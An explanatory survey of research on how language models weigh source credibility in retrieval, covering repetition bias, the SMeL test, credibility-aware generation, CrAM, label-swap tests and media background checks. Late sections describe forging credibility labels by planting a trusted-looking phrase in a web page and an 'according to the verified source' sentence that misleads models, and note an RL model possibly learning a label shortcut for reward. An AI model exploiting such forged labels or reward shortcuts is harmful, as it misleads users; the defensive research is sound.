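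All the results on the ranking come from forced choices about synthetic data. The models read tidy tables in English and couldn't reason step by step or write their own answers. Schuster and colleagues partly relaxed the forced choice by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". When no sources were shown, this was arguably the right answer, since nothing distinguished the two tables, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. The highest average was 59.4%, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources with this option available.

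### Repetition outweighs the source

The ranking held when each claim appeared once. Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against two social media sources that agreed with each other, and varied how the agreement appeared on the page.

| What supported the social media claim | Average change in preference | Claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 points | Social media |
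| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 points | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6.17 points | Government |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice. A second copy from the same user had almost nine-tenths of the effect of one from a different user. When a single table carried both users' names, the models kept the government's claim, even though this version had as many sources as two tables from different users.

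The odds rule treats a second independent user very differently from a repeat of the first user's table. Suppose the agency is right with probability 0.9 and each user with probability 0.6, so that their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1.5. With one user against the agency, the odds in favour of the agency's version are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1. A second, independent user who agrees with the first lowers them to 9/1.5², or 4 to 1, which reduces the probability from about 0.86 to 0.80. The size of this drop depends on the assumed reliabilities, and two sufficiently reliable users should outweigh the agency. Repeating the first user's table should leave the odds unchanged, whatever the reliabilities.

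Repetition also led most models to favour an unattributed table that appeared twice over an attributed one that appeared once, reversing their usual preference. The effect was stronger when neither table had a source, so attribution still had some influence. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

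Repetition is a fairly clear danger for search agents, because their searches often return pages they have already opened. If a second search returned the forum post about Ostrey Bridge, the agent's input would contain it twice, with no new evidence. The four pages that give 4 May would have an even greater advantage, whether or not anyone had checked the date after the agency published it. However, the experiment used exact copies placed close together, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for reworded pages in a long search history.

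### Telling the model to ignore repetition

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to consider credibility. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility before choosing, and added that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

The instruction strengthened the models' original preferences but usually didn't restore the original ranking. It reduced the effect of repeating one user more than the effect of two different users agreeing, which is appropriate because two users can be real corroboration. The test is optimistic, since few chatbot users would think to warn the model about repetition.

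### Training the effect away

The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task. They used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept one copy, the teacher, fixed and trained the other, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice.

1. The teacher reads a conflict in which each table appears once, and the program records its probabilities for A and B.
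2. The student reads the same conflict.
3. The student also reads a version in which one of the tables, chosen at random, appears twice.
4. Training adjusts the student so that both of its answers move closer to the teacher's answer from step 1.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In both terms, the teacher has seen each table only once. The first term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour in place, and the second penalises it for changing its answer because of a repeat. The researchers then trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to preserve more of the original preferences.

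The training data covered 12 entities and only two types of source, newspapers and private individuals. The test used the other 361 entities with government and social media sources. In combination with a prompt about credibility, the training had these effects on the model, averaged over seven runs:

| Sources in conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government, before and after |
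|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first case and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources in the first case, and the preference grew in the second. The method worked on types of source that were absent from training, which suggests that the student model learned something general about repetition.

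The second row also shows that the original preference was weak. Before training, this model favoured government over social media by 3.4 points, while a repeated table moved it by 33.2 points, nearly ten times as much. After training, the preference was only slightly larger than the remaining effect of repetition.

Schuster and colleagues tested the fix on one small model and don't know whether it works for other kinds of conflict or in more realistic settings. They note that deleting the duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their experiment. On the web, copies are harder to recognise, and deleting them without considering their sources could discard real corroboration. The fix also trains the student towards the teacher's preferences, so a model that starts with a poor ranking of sources will tend to keep it.

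### The SMeL Test

A search assistant does much that a forced choice between two tables doesn't test, such as deciding whether to answer at all and choosing what to put in a summary. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines both. It uses seven types of source, listed here in roughly descending order of trustworthiness: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the fan fiction site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial documents with no known author.

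GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of each source. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, and a character in a fan fiction story recalls it as $9.5 billion. Every document came with a web address, and the relevant ones were mixed with irrelevant pages, as they might be in real search results. The models were prompted to judge the quality of their sources and ignore the untrustworthy ones.

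The test has three tasks.

1. *Ignoring dubious sources.* The model gets a question and a single relevant document, which comes from 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown author. It should decline to answer.
2. *Resolving contradictions.* A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different numbers. The model should give the reliable document's number.
3. *Active filtering.* The model writes a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, each with a fact that the other lacks. It should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

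The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the fan fiction when the two disagreed. Yet it included the fan fiction's claim in nearly half of its summaries, and it almost never declined to answer when fan fiction was its only source. These models could compare two sources well but failed to recognise when a source was too poor to use.

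When documents contradict each other, a "low" credibility label only has to rank one below another. When a search returns a single relevant page, the model needs a threshold for deciding whether a page labeled "low" is good enough to use. Under the odds rule, a source that is right slightly more often than wrong is still better than no source, so repeating its answer can be rational. But Ahdritz and Kleiman had told the models to decline unless they were confident, and most of the models answered anyway.

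Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally did better than other models. The small reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o, which is probably much larger. Size alone helped little. Gemma 3 27B did meaningfully better than the 4B version in only one category of the contradiction task, and the larger Llama 3 model was arguably worse than the smaller one there.

Reddit influenced all the models more than any other unreliable source did. In the summary task, o3 used the Reddit document's fact between 61% and 87% of the time, depending on which reliable source accompanied it. The scoring counts every such use as a failure, but some may be defensible, because Ahdritz and Kleiman themselves class Reddit, unlike fan fiction, as potentially trustworthy.

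### Real articles

A model could discount a fan fiction story because of its style, without looking at its web address. The SMeL Test therefore measures the combined effect of a source's name and style, whereas Schuster and colleagues removed style as a factor by using tables. Ahdritz and Kleiman reduced the difference in style by using 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. In each pair, one article came from Reuters and the other from a source that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. A language model inserted a contradiction about a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair.

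Error rates rose for the models with results on both sets:

| Model | Synthetic documents | Real articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 24.0% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the news articles were harder because their styles were more alike. If so, the models succeeded on the synthetic documents partly by recognising style, and they would do worse with an unreliable site whose articles read like a news agency's.

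The test counts "I don't know" as an error in this task, and Gemini gave that answer 22% of the time, so it seems to have chosen the unreliable article's version in only about 2% of cases. Declining to answer does much less harm than repeating a false claim. In one case where it declined, Gemini noted that two documents disagreed about whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink, and added that the Reuters document was more trustworthy, but still did not choose between them.

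These figures are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well make fewer errors, particularly since reasoning helped. But larger size helped only a little, so greater general ability may not remove the problem by itself.

### Rating a source and acting on the rating

According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, every model they tested could correctly identify the better sources when asked directly, but failures occurred when the models had to use that judgment while doing another task.

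One of Gemini's summaries shows how this happens. The model had a Wikipedia-style article and a fan fiction story about the same fictional agency. It wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source and that it would use the story only if something else supported it. Its first draft still mentioned that the agency might run grants for local projects, which only the story had suggested. The final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program", even though the warning was still in the model's notes.

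Schuster and colleagues found a related mismatch between which of two sources models called more credible when asked directly and which they preferred when answering questions. They made 195 comparisons, covering 15 contrasts between sources and 13 models. Asking directly produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction in 139 comparisons and reversed a significant preference in 38. The models also agreed with one another more when asked directly (0.77) than when answering questions (0.59).

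A developer therefore can't find out how a model treats sources by asking it to rate them. The ratings will usually make the model look more discerning than it is, and about one time in five they will be the reverse of how it actually treats the sources. A better check is to attribute the same claim to different sources and see whether the model's answer changes.

The gap may also be a reason to use two model calls, one to rate the documents and discard the worst, and another to write the answer from the rest. The fan fiction would then never reach the second call. The ratings would still be imperfect, because models' ratings of news outlets correlate only modestly with those of human experts. Filtering by source would also keep repeated copies from acceptable sources and discard the forum post about the bridge even if its author worked there.

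Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute the problem partly to how models are trained. Developers train them on huge numbers of documents from very different sources, usually without metadata, so a model has to infer the kind of source largely from the style. Models also rarely see several documents on the same subject together, so they get little practice comparing them. One remedy they propose is to include metadata such as web domains from the start of training. Credibility-aware generation instead adds labels when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

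## Training models to weight documents by credibility

Credibility-aware generation (CAG) fine-tunes a model to use credibility labels when it answers. In a 2024 test, it nearly doubled a small model's score on news questions where three-quarters of the articles were fake. But the labels in that test were correct by design, and a model that follows labels closely performs poorly when they are wrong. Later researchers have tried weighting documents without fine-tuning, and have also tried training models not to let a label determine the answer.

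### How CAG trains a model

Pan and colleagues put a phrase such as "High credibility of text:" in front of each document in the input. They made their training examples from existing collections of questions, documents and correct answers.

1. A program divides the material into units, some of them whole documents and some single sentences.
2. A retrieval model called SPLADE scores how well each unit matches the question, and the program sorts the units into high, medium and low credibility.
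3. GPT-3.5 reads the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation of the answer that takes the labels into account.
4. This explanation replaces the original short answer, and the model in training learns to write it from the question and the labelled documents alone.

GPT-3.5 was poor at using labels, so in step 3 it receives the correct answer and only has to justify it. Step 4 is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes each word of the explanation more probable given the input and the words before it. The fine-tuned model learns what the labels are for by imitating explanations that use them.

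SPLADE must sometimes have given a low label to the document with the answer, and GPT-3.5 then presumably had to justify an answer from that document. That may have been useful, since it would teach the model that a document with a low label can still contain the answer.

### The scoring rule

For testing, Pan and colleagues combined relevance, age and source in one rule:

Cred = min(max(R − floor(T/threshold), 1), S)

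- R is the document's relevance to the question: 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low.
- T is the time between the document's publication and the question.
- The threshold is how long news on that question stays current. A language model chose it from five options between one week and six months, with three votes per question.
- "Floor" means rounding down, so a document loses one level for every full threshold period that has passed. The "max" stops it from falling below 1.
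- S is the reliability of the source, also from 1 to 3. The "min" takes whichever is lower, S or the relevance level after the deduction for age.

Suppose the question about Ostrey Bridge has a threshold of 30 days, all the pages match the question closely, and the developer gives unrated websites a source level of 2.

| Page | R | Age (T) | After deduction for age | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
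| Roads agency's notice | 3 | 40 days | 2 | 3 | 2 (medium) |
| Aggregator's rewrite | 3 | 2 days | 3 | 2 | 2 (medium) |
| Anonymous forum post | 3 | 6 days | 3 | 1 | 1 (low) |

The notice gets the same label as the aggregator's rewrite that garbled it, because the notice loses a level for its age and the rewrite, published later, does not. The notice's label also depends heavily on the age threshold. A two-week threshold would make it low, the same as the forum post's, and a three-month threshold would make it high.

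Taking the minimum also hides the reason for a label. A "low" label can mean that a document is irrelevant, out of date or untrustworthy, and each needs different treatment. For example, an old notice is still good evidence of what the agency once planned.

### Results on fake news

The benchmark has seven sets of questions. In five, most of the difficulty comes from irrelevant documents. The sixth has 321 questions about recent events, with outdated articles mixed in, and the seventh has 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with fake articles mixed in.

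One news question asks which Republican dropped out of the 2024 presidential race the previous weekend. The correct answer is Mike Pence. The input has three machine-written items about Nikki Haley, all labelled low-credibility, and one real article, labelled high-credibility, which reports that the former vice president has suspended his campaign. Two of the fake items report that Haley has quit. The third denies it, so its main claim is true even though it has the same low label.

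These are the scores when 75% of the articles were fake:

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | After CAG training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.204 | 0.315 | 0.613 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.483 |
| ChatGPT (2023 version) | 0.231 | 0.408 | not trained |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. Without credibility labels, all four models scored lower than that, which suggests that the fake articles misled them. CAG training helped a great deal, but the best model still answered nearly 40% of the questions wrong, even though no fake article had a high credibility label.

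Training on labels doesn't explain all of the gain. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on the same questions with the original short answers and no labels. Given labels at test time, this control model scored 0.383 in the main results (and about 0.42 in an appendix), not far below the CAG version's 0.442. When only half the articles were fake, the control scored slightly higher than the CAG version, 0.481 to 0.473. CAG's advantage was much larger on the questions about recent events (0.826 to 0.589) and on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from several documents (0.509 to 0.372). The study had no such control for Mistral, which gained the most.

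The scoring may also favour CAG, because an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it, and CAG models write long explanations. On one set of questions, the answers from CAG-7B were about 1.7 times as long as those from LLaMA-2 7B with labels.

ChatGPT was more sensitive to labels than the case for CAG suggests. With half the articles fake, labels in the prompt raised its score from 0.340 to 0.604, above both LLaMA-based CAG models. With 75% fake, a prompt that asked it to reason about the documents and their credibility brought its score to 0.450, just above CAG-7B. All of these models are now old, and I expect current ones to need less help using labels.

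### Labelling or discarding weak documents

Pan and colleagues argue against simply deleting documents with low credibility labels, because the labels are imprecise and deletion also removes any useful information the documents contain.

Deleting documents with low labels becomes riskier as the number of documents a question needs grows. To find out where the director of a film was born, a model may need one page about the film and another about the director. The second page may not mention the film at all, so a retriever could easily score it as irrelevant. If each needed document has a 10% chance of a mistaken low label, deletion removes at least one 19% of the time when the question needs two documents, and 34% of the time when it needs four.

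On all seven datasets, CAG-7B beat every model that had its low-credibility documents removed. But those models also lacked CAG's training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of keeping the documents. On the fake news dataset, the control model with those documents removed scored 0.408, only 3.4 points below CAG-7B.

Comparing labels with deletion within each untrained model is fairer, and the results are mixed. ChatGPT did better with labels on six of the seven sets, while Mistral did better with deletion on five. On the questions about recent events, deletion beat labels for all seven models without CAG training, often by more than ten points. An outdated article probably contains little that helps answer such questions, so deleting it loses less.

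ChatGPT scored only 0.291 on the fake news with the low-credibility documents deleted. This is hard to explain, because the deletion should have removed every fake article. A possible reason is that the rule takes the lower of two levels, so a real article from a reputable outlet would also get a low label if SPLADE rated it irrelevant. Deletion might then have left some questions with no articles.

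### What the labels measured

The labels in CAG's training data were based entirely on relevance, so the model never saw an example in which "low" meant a poor source. It learned to prefer documents with a high label, and this preference carried over to fake news, where the labels had a different meaning. A developer can therefore change how the labels are made without retraining the model, but the model has learned nothing about which sources deserve a high label.

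For the fake news test, Pan and colleagues gave every machine-written article a low source-credibility level and every article from a reputable news site a high one. The test therefore measures how well a model follows correct ratings, but not how well it would perform with a real rating service, which has no score for most websites and sometimes gets one wrong.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of better relevance labels by replacing SPLADE's labels with perfect ones, which marked the passages needed for the answer as high and everything else as low.

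| Question set | CAG-7B, SPLADE's labels | CAG-7B, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMHQA | 0.562 | 0.698 |
| MuSiQue | 0.340 | 0.626 |
| ASQA | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| Average | 0.466 | 0.610 |

With perfect labels, the 13B model averaged 0.610, the same as the smaller model, so label accuracy was evidently the main limit on performance. Most of the improvement came from MuSiQue, where up to 90% of the passages are distractors. A perfect label nearly identifies the answer, which no publisher rating could do, so these figures are an upper bound that source ratings are unlikely to approach.

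When Pan and colleagues gave four models without CAG training a ten-level credibility scale instead of a three-level one, scores fell in 12 of 16 comparisons. The models apparently couldn't use the extra detail, and SPLADE's scores may not have been accurate enough to support ten levels.

### Reducing attention to weak documents

Fine-tuning takes computing power and suitable training data. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), like one version of CrEst, avoids it by changing how much attention a model gives each document while it answers. A language model contains many components called attention heads. Each head uses weights that add up to 1 to set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the processing of the current one.

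CrAM first rescales the documents' credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

s̄ = (s − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score)

The method multiplies each attention weight on a document's text by that document's normalized credibility score, s̄. It leaves the weights on the question unchanged, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For example, if an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to a false document, 0.3 to a reliable one and 0.2 to the question, and the documents' credibility scores of 1 and 10 are normalized to 0 and 1, the new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

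The formula uses only relative scores, which is a weakness. If the two documents score 9 and 10, the one with 9 also drops to zero.

CrAM modifies only the attention heads that most affect whether the model gives a false document's answer. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one false document, and measured how far modifying each head on its own lowered the probability of the false answer. Most heads made almost no difference. Deng and colleagues then used a second set of 100 questions to choose how many heads to modify. This setup took under 43 minutes. Modifying every head in Llama 3 8B, instead of only the selected ones, lowered its score by 12.9 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 14.5 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

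In the main test, each question came with four passages from Wikipedia and one false news story written by GPT-3.5. Llama 3 8B answered 55.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with no documents and 64.3% with the four genuine passages. Adding the false story lowered its score to 36.8%, well below its score with no documents. The table shows how much accuracy three remedies recovered.

| Remedy | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
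|---|---|---|
| State the scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Remove low-scoring documents | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

(With perfect scores, removal leaves only the four genuine passages, so its figure is the 64.3% above.)

When the scores are perfect, there is little reason to keep the false stories. CrAM did better than the genuine passages alone on Natural Questions, but largely because the false stories contained the right answer, as in the claim that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. After Deng and colleagues blanked out the correct answers, CrAM did worse than the genuine passages alone in four of six comparisons. Keeping documents helps when the scores are unreliable. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat removal in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

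CrAM also did better than CAG-13B, which has the same base model, when the input contained one, two or three false stories. The measure penalised CAG's long answers, but CrAM still did better in most cases when any answer containing the right words counted as correct.

These results haven't held up well on harder questions. *ReliableRAG* tested CrAM on questions that require facts from several documents, using credibility scores from a language model. In seven of nine comparisons, CrAM produced fewer exact answers than stating the scores in the prompt did. ReliableRAG's own method splits each document into single facts and scores those, because a misleading document may be mostly true. With Llama 3 8B and model-generated scores, it answered 40.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, versus 38.6% when low-scoring documents were removed, and its lead was larger on the other two datasets.

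### Swapping the labels

CAG and CrAM both assume that a better label should change the answer. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue instead that the text of the evidence should determine a fact-checker's verdict. Because labels can be wrong, outdated or forged, they think labels should affect only the fact-checker's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence.

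In the TrustSwap test, a model receives a claim with labelled evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The model then repeats the task with the high and low credibility labels swapped and every text and source name unchanged. The test covers 1,584 claims, with labels based on Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, a manual list of about 150 domains and rules for domain endings such as .gov.

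Confidence and requests for more evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, so the models interpreted the labels correctly. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts for the Qwen3 models, and up to 50% for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. Most of these changes were to or from "insufficient evidence", which is arguably reasonable when every source has become less trustworthy.

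Some verdicts reversed when a document's credibility label changed. One claim was that people didn't practise social distancing at the funeral of the congressman John Lewis. The evidence included a Facebook post stating that the church's pastor had referred to social distancing. When this post's label changed from low to high, a Qwen3 model's verdict went from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. "Refutes" is correct, so the new label improved the answer, but it is worrying that the model gave the wrong answer with the same confidence when it had the same text.

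The rule that labels should never change a verdict seems too strict to me, and Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible. With the pages about Ostrey Bridge, for example, a model has little to go on except the sources. Weighing evidence by reliability can also explain a reversal when all the trusted sources lose their labels together, if the model's prior already favored one answer, though Su and colleagues argue that it can't. A source that is right 95% of the time raises a prior probability of 0.1 to 0.68, but one that is right 80% of the time raises it only to 0.31, so a lower label would correctly reverse the verdict. It is unknown how many of the reversals were of this kind.

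### Reinforcement learning

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on 311 claims. For each claim, a model wrote eight answers, each answer received a numerical reward, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward depended on the answer's format, verdict and citation of evidence, and did not include source labels.

The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, nevertheless became more sensitive to labels. The share of confident verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The whole increase came from verdicts that changed to "insufficient evidence", and complete reversals became rarer. The training data is a possible cause, because the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim that had a source with a low label, and a model could earn rewards by learning that shortcut. However,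 the shortcut would not most directly produce this pattern of changes.

Su and colleagues then showed the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. Schuster and colleagues used a similar fix for repetition bias. With Su's training, the 4-billion-parameter model changed its verdict 7% to 35% less often in four of six settings, without losing accuracy. The training didn't reduce complete reversals, and it had no detectable effect on the larger model. Adding rewards for confidence that matched the sources' reliability didn't help either.

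Explaining the rule in the prompt made things worse for the small trained model, raising changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "insufficient evidence", probably because the same prompt advised against a firm verdict when only weak sources were available.

Other developers have put source quality into the reward itself. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), a small model learns which retrieval agents should handle a query. Part of its reward is

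α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust

where trust means the credibility of the sources that the agents returned, and α sets the balance. Another language model scores both. The small model can therefore learn only that judge's idea of a good source.

### Wrong and forged labels

A simple calculation shows why training a model to follow labels is a gamble on their quality. Suppose two documents conflict and one of them is right. Let q be the probability that the right one has the better label, and f the probability that the model follows the labels instead of guessing. Its accuracy is then

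f × q + (1 − f)/2

Training a model to follow credibility labels more often helps only if the labels rank genuine passages above false ones more than half the time. In the CrAM experiments, GPT-3.5's scores did so about 80% of the time. At that rate, a model that follows the labels 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random is right 59% of the time, and one that follows them 90% of the time is right 77% of the time. If someone tampers with the labels so that they rank the passages correctly only 20% of the time, these figures fall to 41% and 23%.

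In the *ReliableRAG* experiments, replacing perfect credibility scores with machine-generated ones cut Llama 3 8B's result on HotpotQA from 48.4% to 38.5% when the prompt stated the scores, and from 50.8% to 33.4% with CrAM. The result fell more with CrAM than with the prompt in six of nine such comparisons.

Real ratings can also fail to separate the sources. One of the sets that Su and colleagues used, from *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), has 400 claims whose sources often conflict. For 197 of them, at least one source had a high credibility label and none had a low one, so discarding low-credibility sources would have changed nothing.

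Forging a credibility label can be as easy as writing a sentence. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) added the sentence "According to the verified source, the answer is", completed with a wrong answer, to trivia questions. The sentence named no source and gave no evidence, but with it, seven of the eight models tested got wrong between 45% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. More authoritative wording had a stronger effect.

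CAG's format seems open to the same trick, because its labels are ordinary words in the same input as the documents. A web page could include the phrase "High credibility of text:", and the model might treat whatever followed as a new, trusted document. A developer can strip such phrases from pages before adding the real labels. CrAM is safer in this respect because it applies its scores to the attention weights, where a page can't insert a label. But someone can still write a page to get a high credibility score.

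## Giving models background checks on their sources

A media background check is a short text about an outlet's ownership, funding, leanings and record of accuracy. Like a credibility label, it goes into the model's input beside the document, but it gives reasons rather than just a grade. Models respond strongly to accurate checks, but these are hard to write automatically. In a 2026 test, the best system recovered only about 30% of the facts in reports by human raters.

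### How historians and fact-checkers judge a source

Background checks borrow from source criticism, in which historians ask who made a document, what they knew and what motives they had. *Introduction to the Study of History*, an 1898 manual by the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, describes two stages. The historian first gathers information about the author, such as their party, interests, prejudices and means of knowing what they reported. The historian then asks of each statement in the document whether the author had a reason to lie about it or was likely to be mistaken.

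The same author can therefore be reliable on some points and not on others. Langlois and Seignobos give extra credit to statements that damage the author's side, and to incidental details that the author had no reason to distort. They warn that the first test is easy to misuse. Charles IX of France was boasting when he declared himself responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, so a historian who reads the statement as a confession will give it too much credit.

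Fact-checkers ask similar questions but look for answers elsewhere. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. One site, minimumwage.com, argued that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. Its "About" page named the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, was behind both.

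All ten fact-checkers found the firm, in just under three and a half minutes on average. Six of the historians and 40% of the students found it, and they took about twice as long, even though the researchers gave a hint to anyone stuck after five minutes. The fact-checkers typically left the site within a minute and searched for what other people had written about it, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the others read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by its own contents.

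Vertical reading misled even people who evaluate documents professionally. In another task, seven historians commented on the references at the foot of an article about bullying, and most took them as a sign of quality. The article came from a small group that had broken away from the main American paediatricians' organisation over adoption by same-sex couples. Even a language model that reads well is in the same position as these historians if it receives only a page's text.

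### What a score leaves out

A score like r treats a source as equally reliable whichever way it reports, but a source with a motive isn't. Suppose an industry-funded site reports job losses from 95% of the wage rises that caused them and from 80% of those that didn't. Its report of job losses has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so it is very weak evidence. If the site reports no job losses, the ratio in favour of that claim is 0.20/0.05, or 4. When the two outcomes are equally common, the site is right 57.5% of the time, and a score based on that figure would give a ratio of about 1.35 in both directions. A sentence about who funds the site lets the model treat the two reports differently.

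Text can also describe a weakness in an outlet's coverage of a single subject. In some human-written reports, that subject is health care, Quebec politics or a particular advertiser.

A low credibility label may also reflect a lack of information about a site rather than evidence against it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 rated a website "low" because it had no information about the site. Human raters had also rated the site low, so the label happened to be right, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to any new or small site. A model given only the label "low" can't distinguish an unknown site from one with a long record of false stories.

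### How a program writes a check

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, tested whether language models could write media background checks. The standard to match was a set of 6,709 reports from the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), with the ratings removed. Each check took five steps.

1. A language model writes a first version from its internal knowledge, given only the outlet's name.
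2. A program puts the name into a fixed list of Google queries. They cover ownership, funding, political leaning, failed fact-checks, retracted articles and a general description. (The paper counts seven queries but lists these six.)
3. The program keeps the top 30 results and excludes MBFC's own site and any site that links to it, which could give away the answers.
4. A smaller model extracts the answer to a set question from each page, such as how the outlet makes its money.
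5. The language model adds these answers to its first version, with an instruction not to delete anything.

This is lateral reading with the steps fixed in advance. Every query contains the original outlet's name, so the program can't search for a new name it finds along the way, as the fact-checkers did with the name of an institute. Schlichtkrull examined 20 MBFC reports and found that 40% contained facts that need such a second step, such as what else the owner publishes. The queries also need a name to start with, so for the anonymous post about Ostrey Bridge, they could find information only about the forum.

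Schlichtkrull scored each generated check by having GPT-3.5 fill in 42 sentence templates with details from MBFC's report, then measuring what share of the resulting facts the check supported. The best system, GPT-3.5 with search, had a fact recall of 26.1%, up from 22.7% without search. It contradicted MBFC on a further 6.3% of the facts. The measure is noisy, since MBFC's own reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but the best system's recall was still less than a third of that.

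In ten checks that Schlichtkrull read closely, seven of the omissions were names, such as the editor's, but three were failed fact-checks, which matter more. Errors can also change a source's apparent motive. According to MBFC, Natural News, a conspiracy and pseudoscience site, is funded by online advertising, but the generated check listed sales of supplements and other products as its main source of income, which would give the site a much more direct reason to attack conventional medicine.

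### Whether incomplete checks help

Schlichtkrull next wrote or collected 20 questions on controversial subjects and known misinformation, and for each took the first two Google results that disagreed. One question was whether Syria had complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A page from SANA, the Syrian state news agency, claimed that Syria had destroyed its entire stockpile. The generated check identified SANA as state-owned, which is a good reason to doubt this claim but a much weaker reason to doubt SANA's reporting on topics such as football results.

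GPT-4 answered questions from one page at a time, once with a generated background check and once without. Eleven researchers in language technology then compared 20 pairs of answers each. In 165 of the 220 comparisons they preferred the answer made with a check, in 26 they preferred the one made without, and in 29 they had no preference. They also rated the answers with checks less misleading, scoring them 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for the answers without checks.

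These are opinions, so they don't measure whether the answers were correct. Both prompts told GPT-4 to explain why the user should or shouldn't trust the source, and a background check supplies material for that explanation. The gap was much smaller when the researchers judged which answer gave a better understanding of the topic: they chose the answer with a check 69 times and the one without 56 times, with 95 ties. The paper reports this difference as significant, but 125 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time.

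The researchers also answered questions themselves from two conflicting pages. Background checks made it easier for them to decide which source to trust (the difficulty fell from 2.88 to 1.95 out of 5) but had no significant effect on how hard the question was to answer.

### Newer models, similar recall

*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) repeated the generation test with eight models. It replaced live Google searches with a fixed store of 21,921 web pages about 200 outlets, so that other researchers can rerun the test cheaply and get comparable results. It also added the outside pages that MBFC's reports cite, which made the test easier for the models.

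The best recall was only 29.85%, from GPT-4o mini with access to the store. The same model reached 28.33% from its internal knowledge alone. Retrieval added an average of 0.9 percentage points across the eight models. GPT-5 mini gained the most, about 3 points, and contradicted MBFC least often. Much of the relevant evidence was in the store, so the later steps of selecting passages and working them into the text probably lose a good deal of it. The models were all small or dated by 2026, and I expect a current research agent that chooses its own searches would do considerably better.

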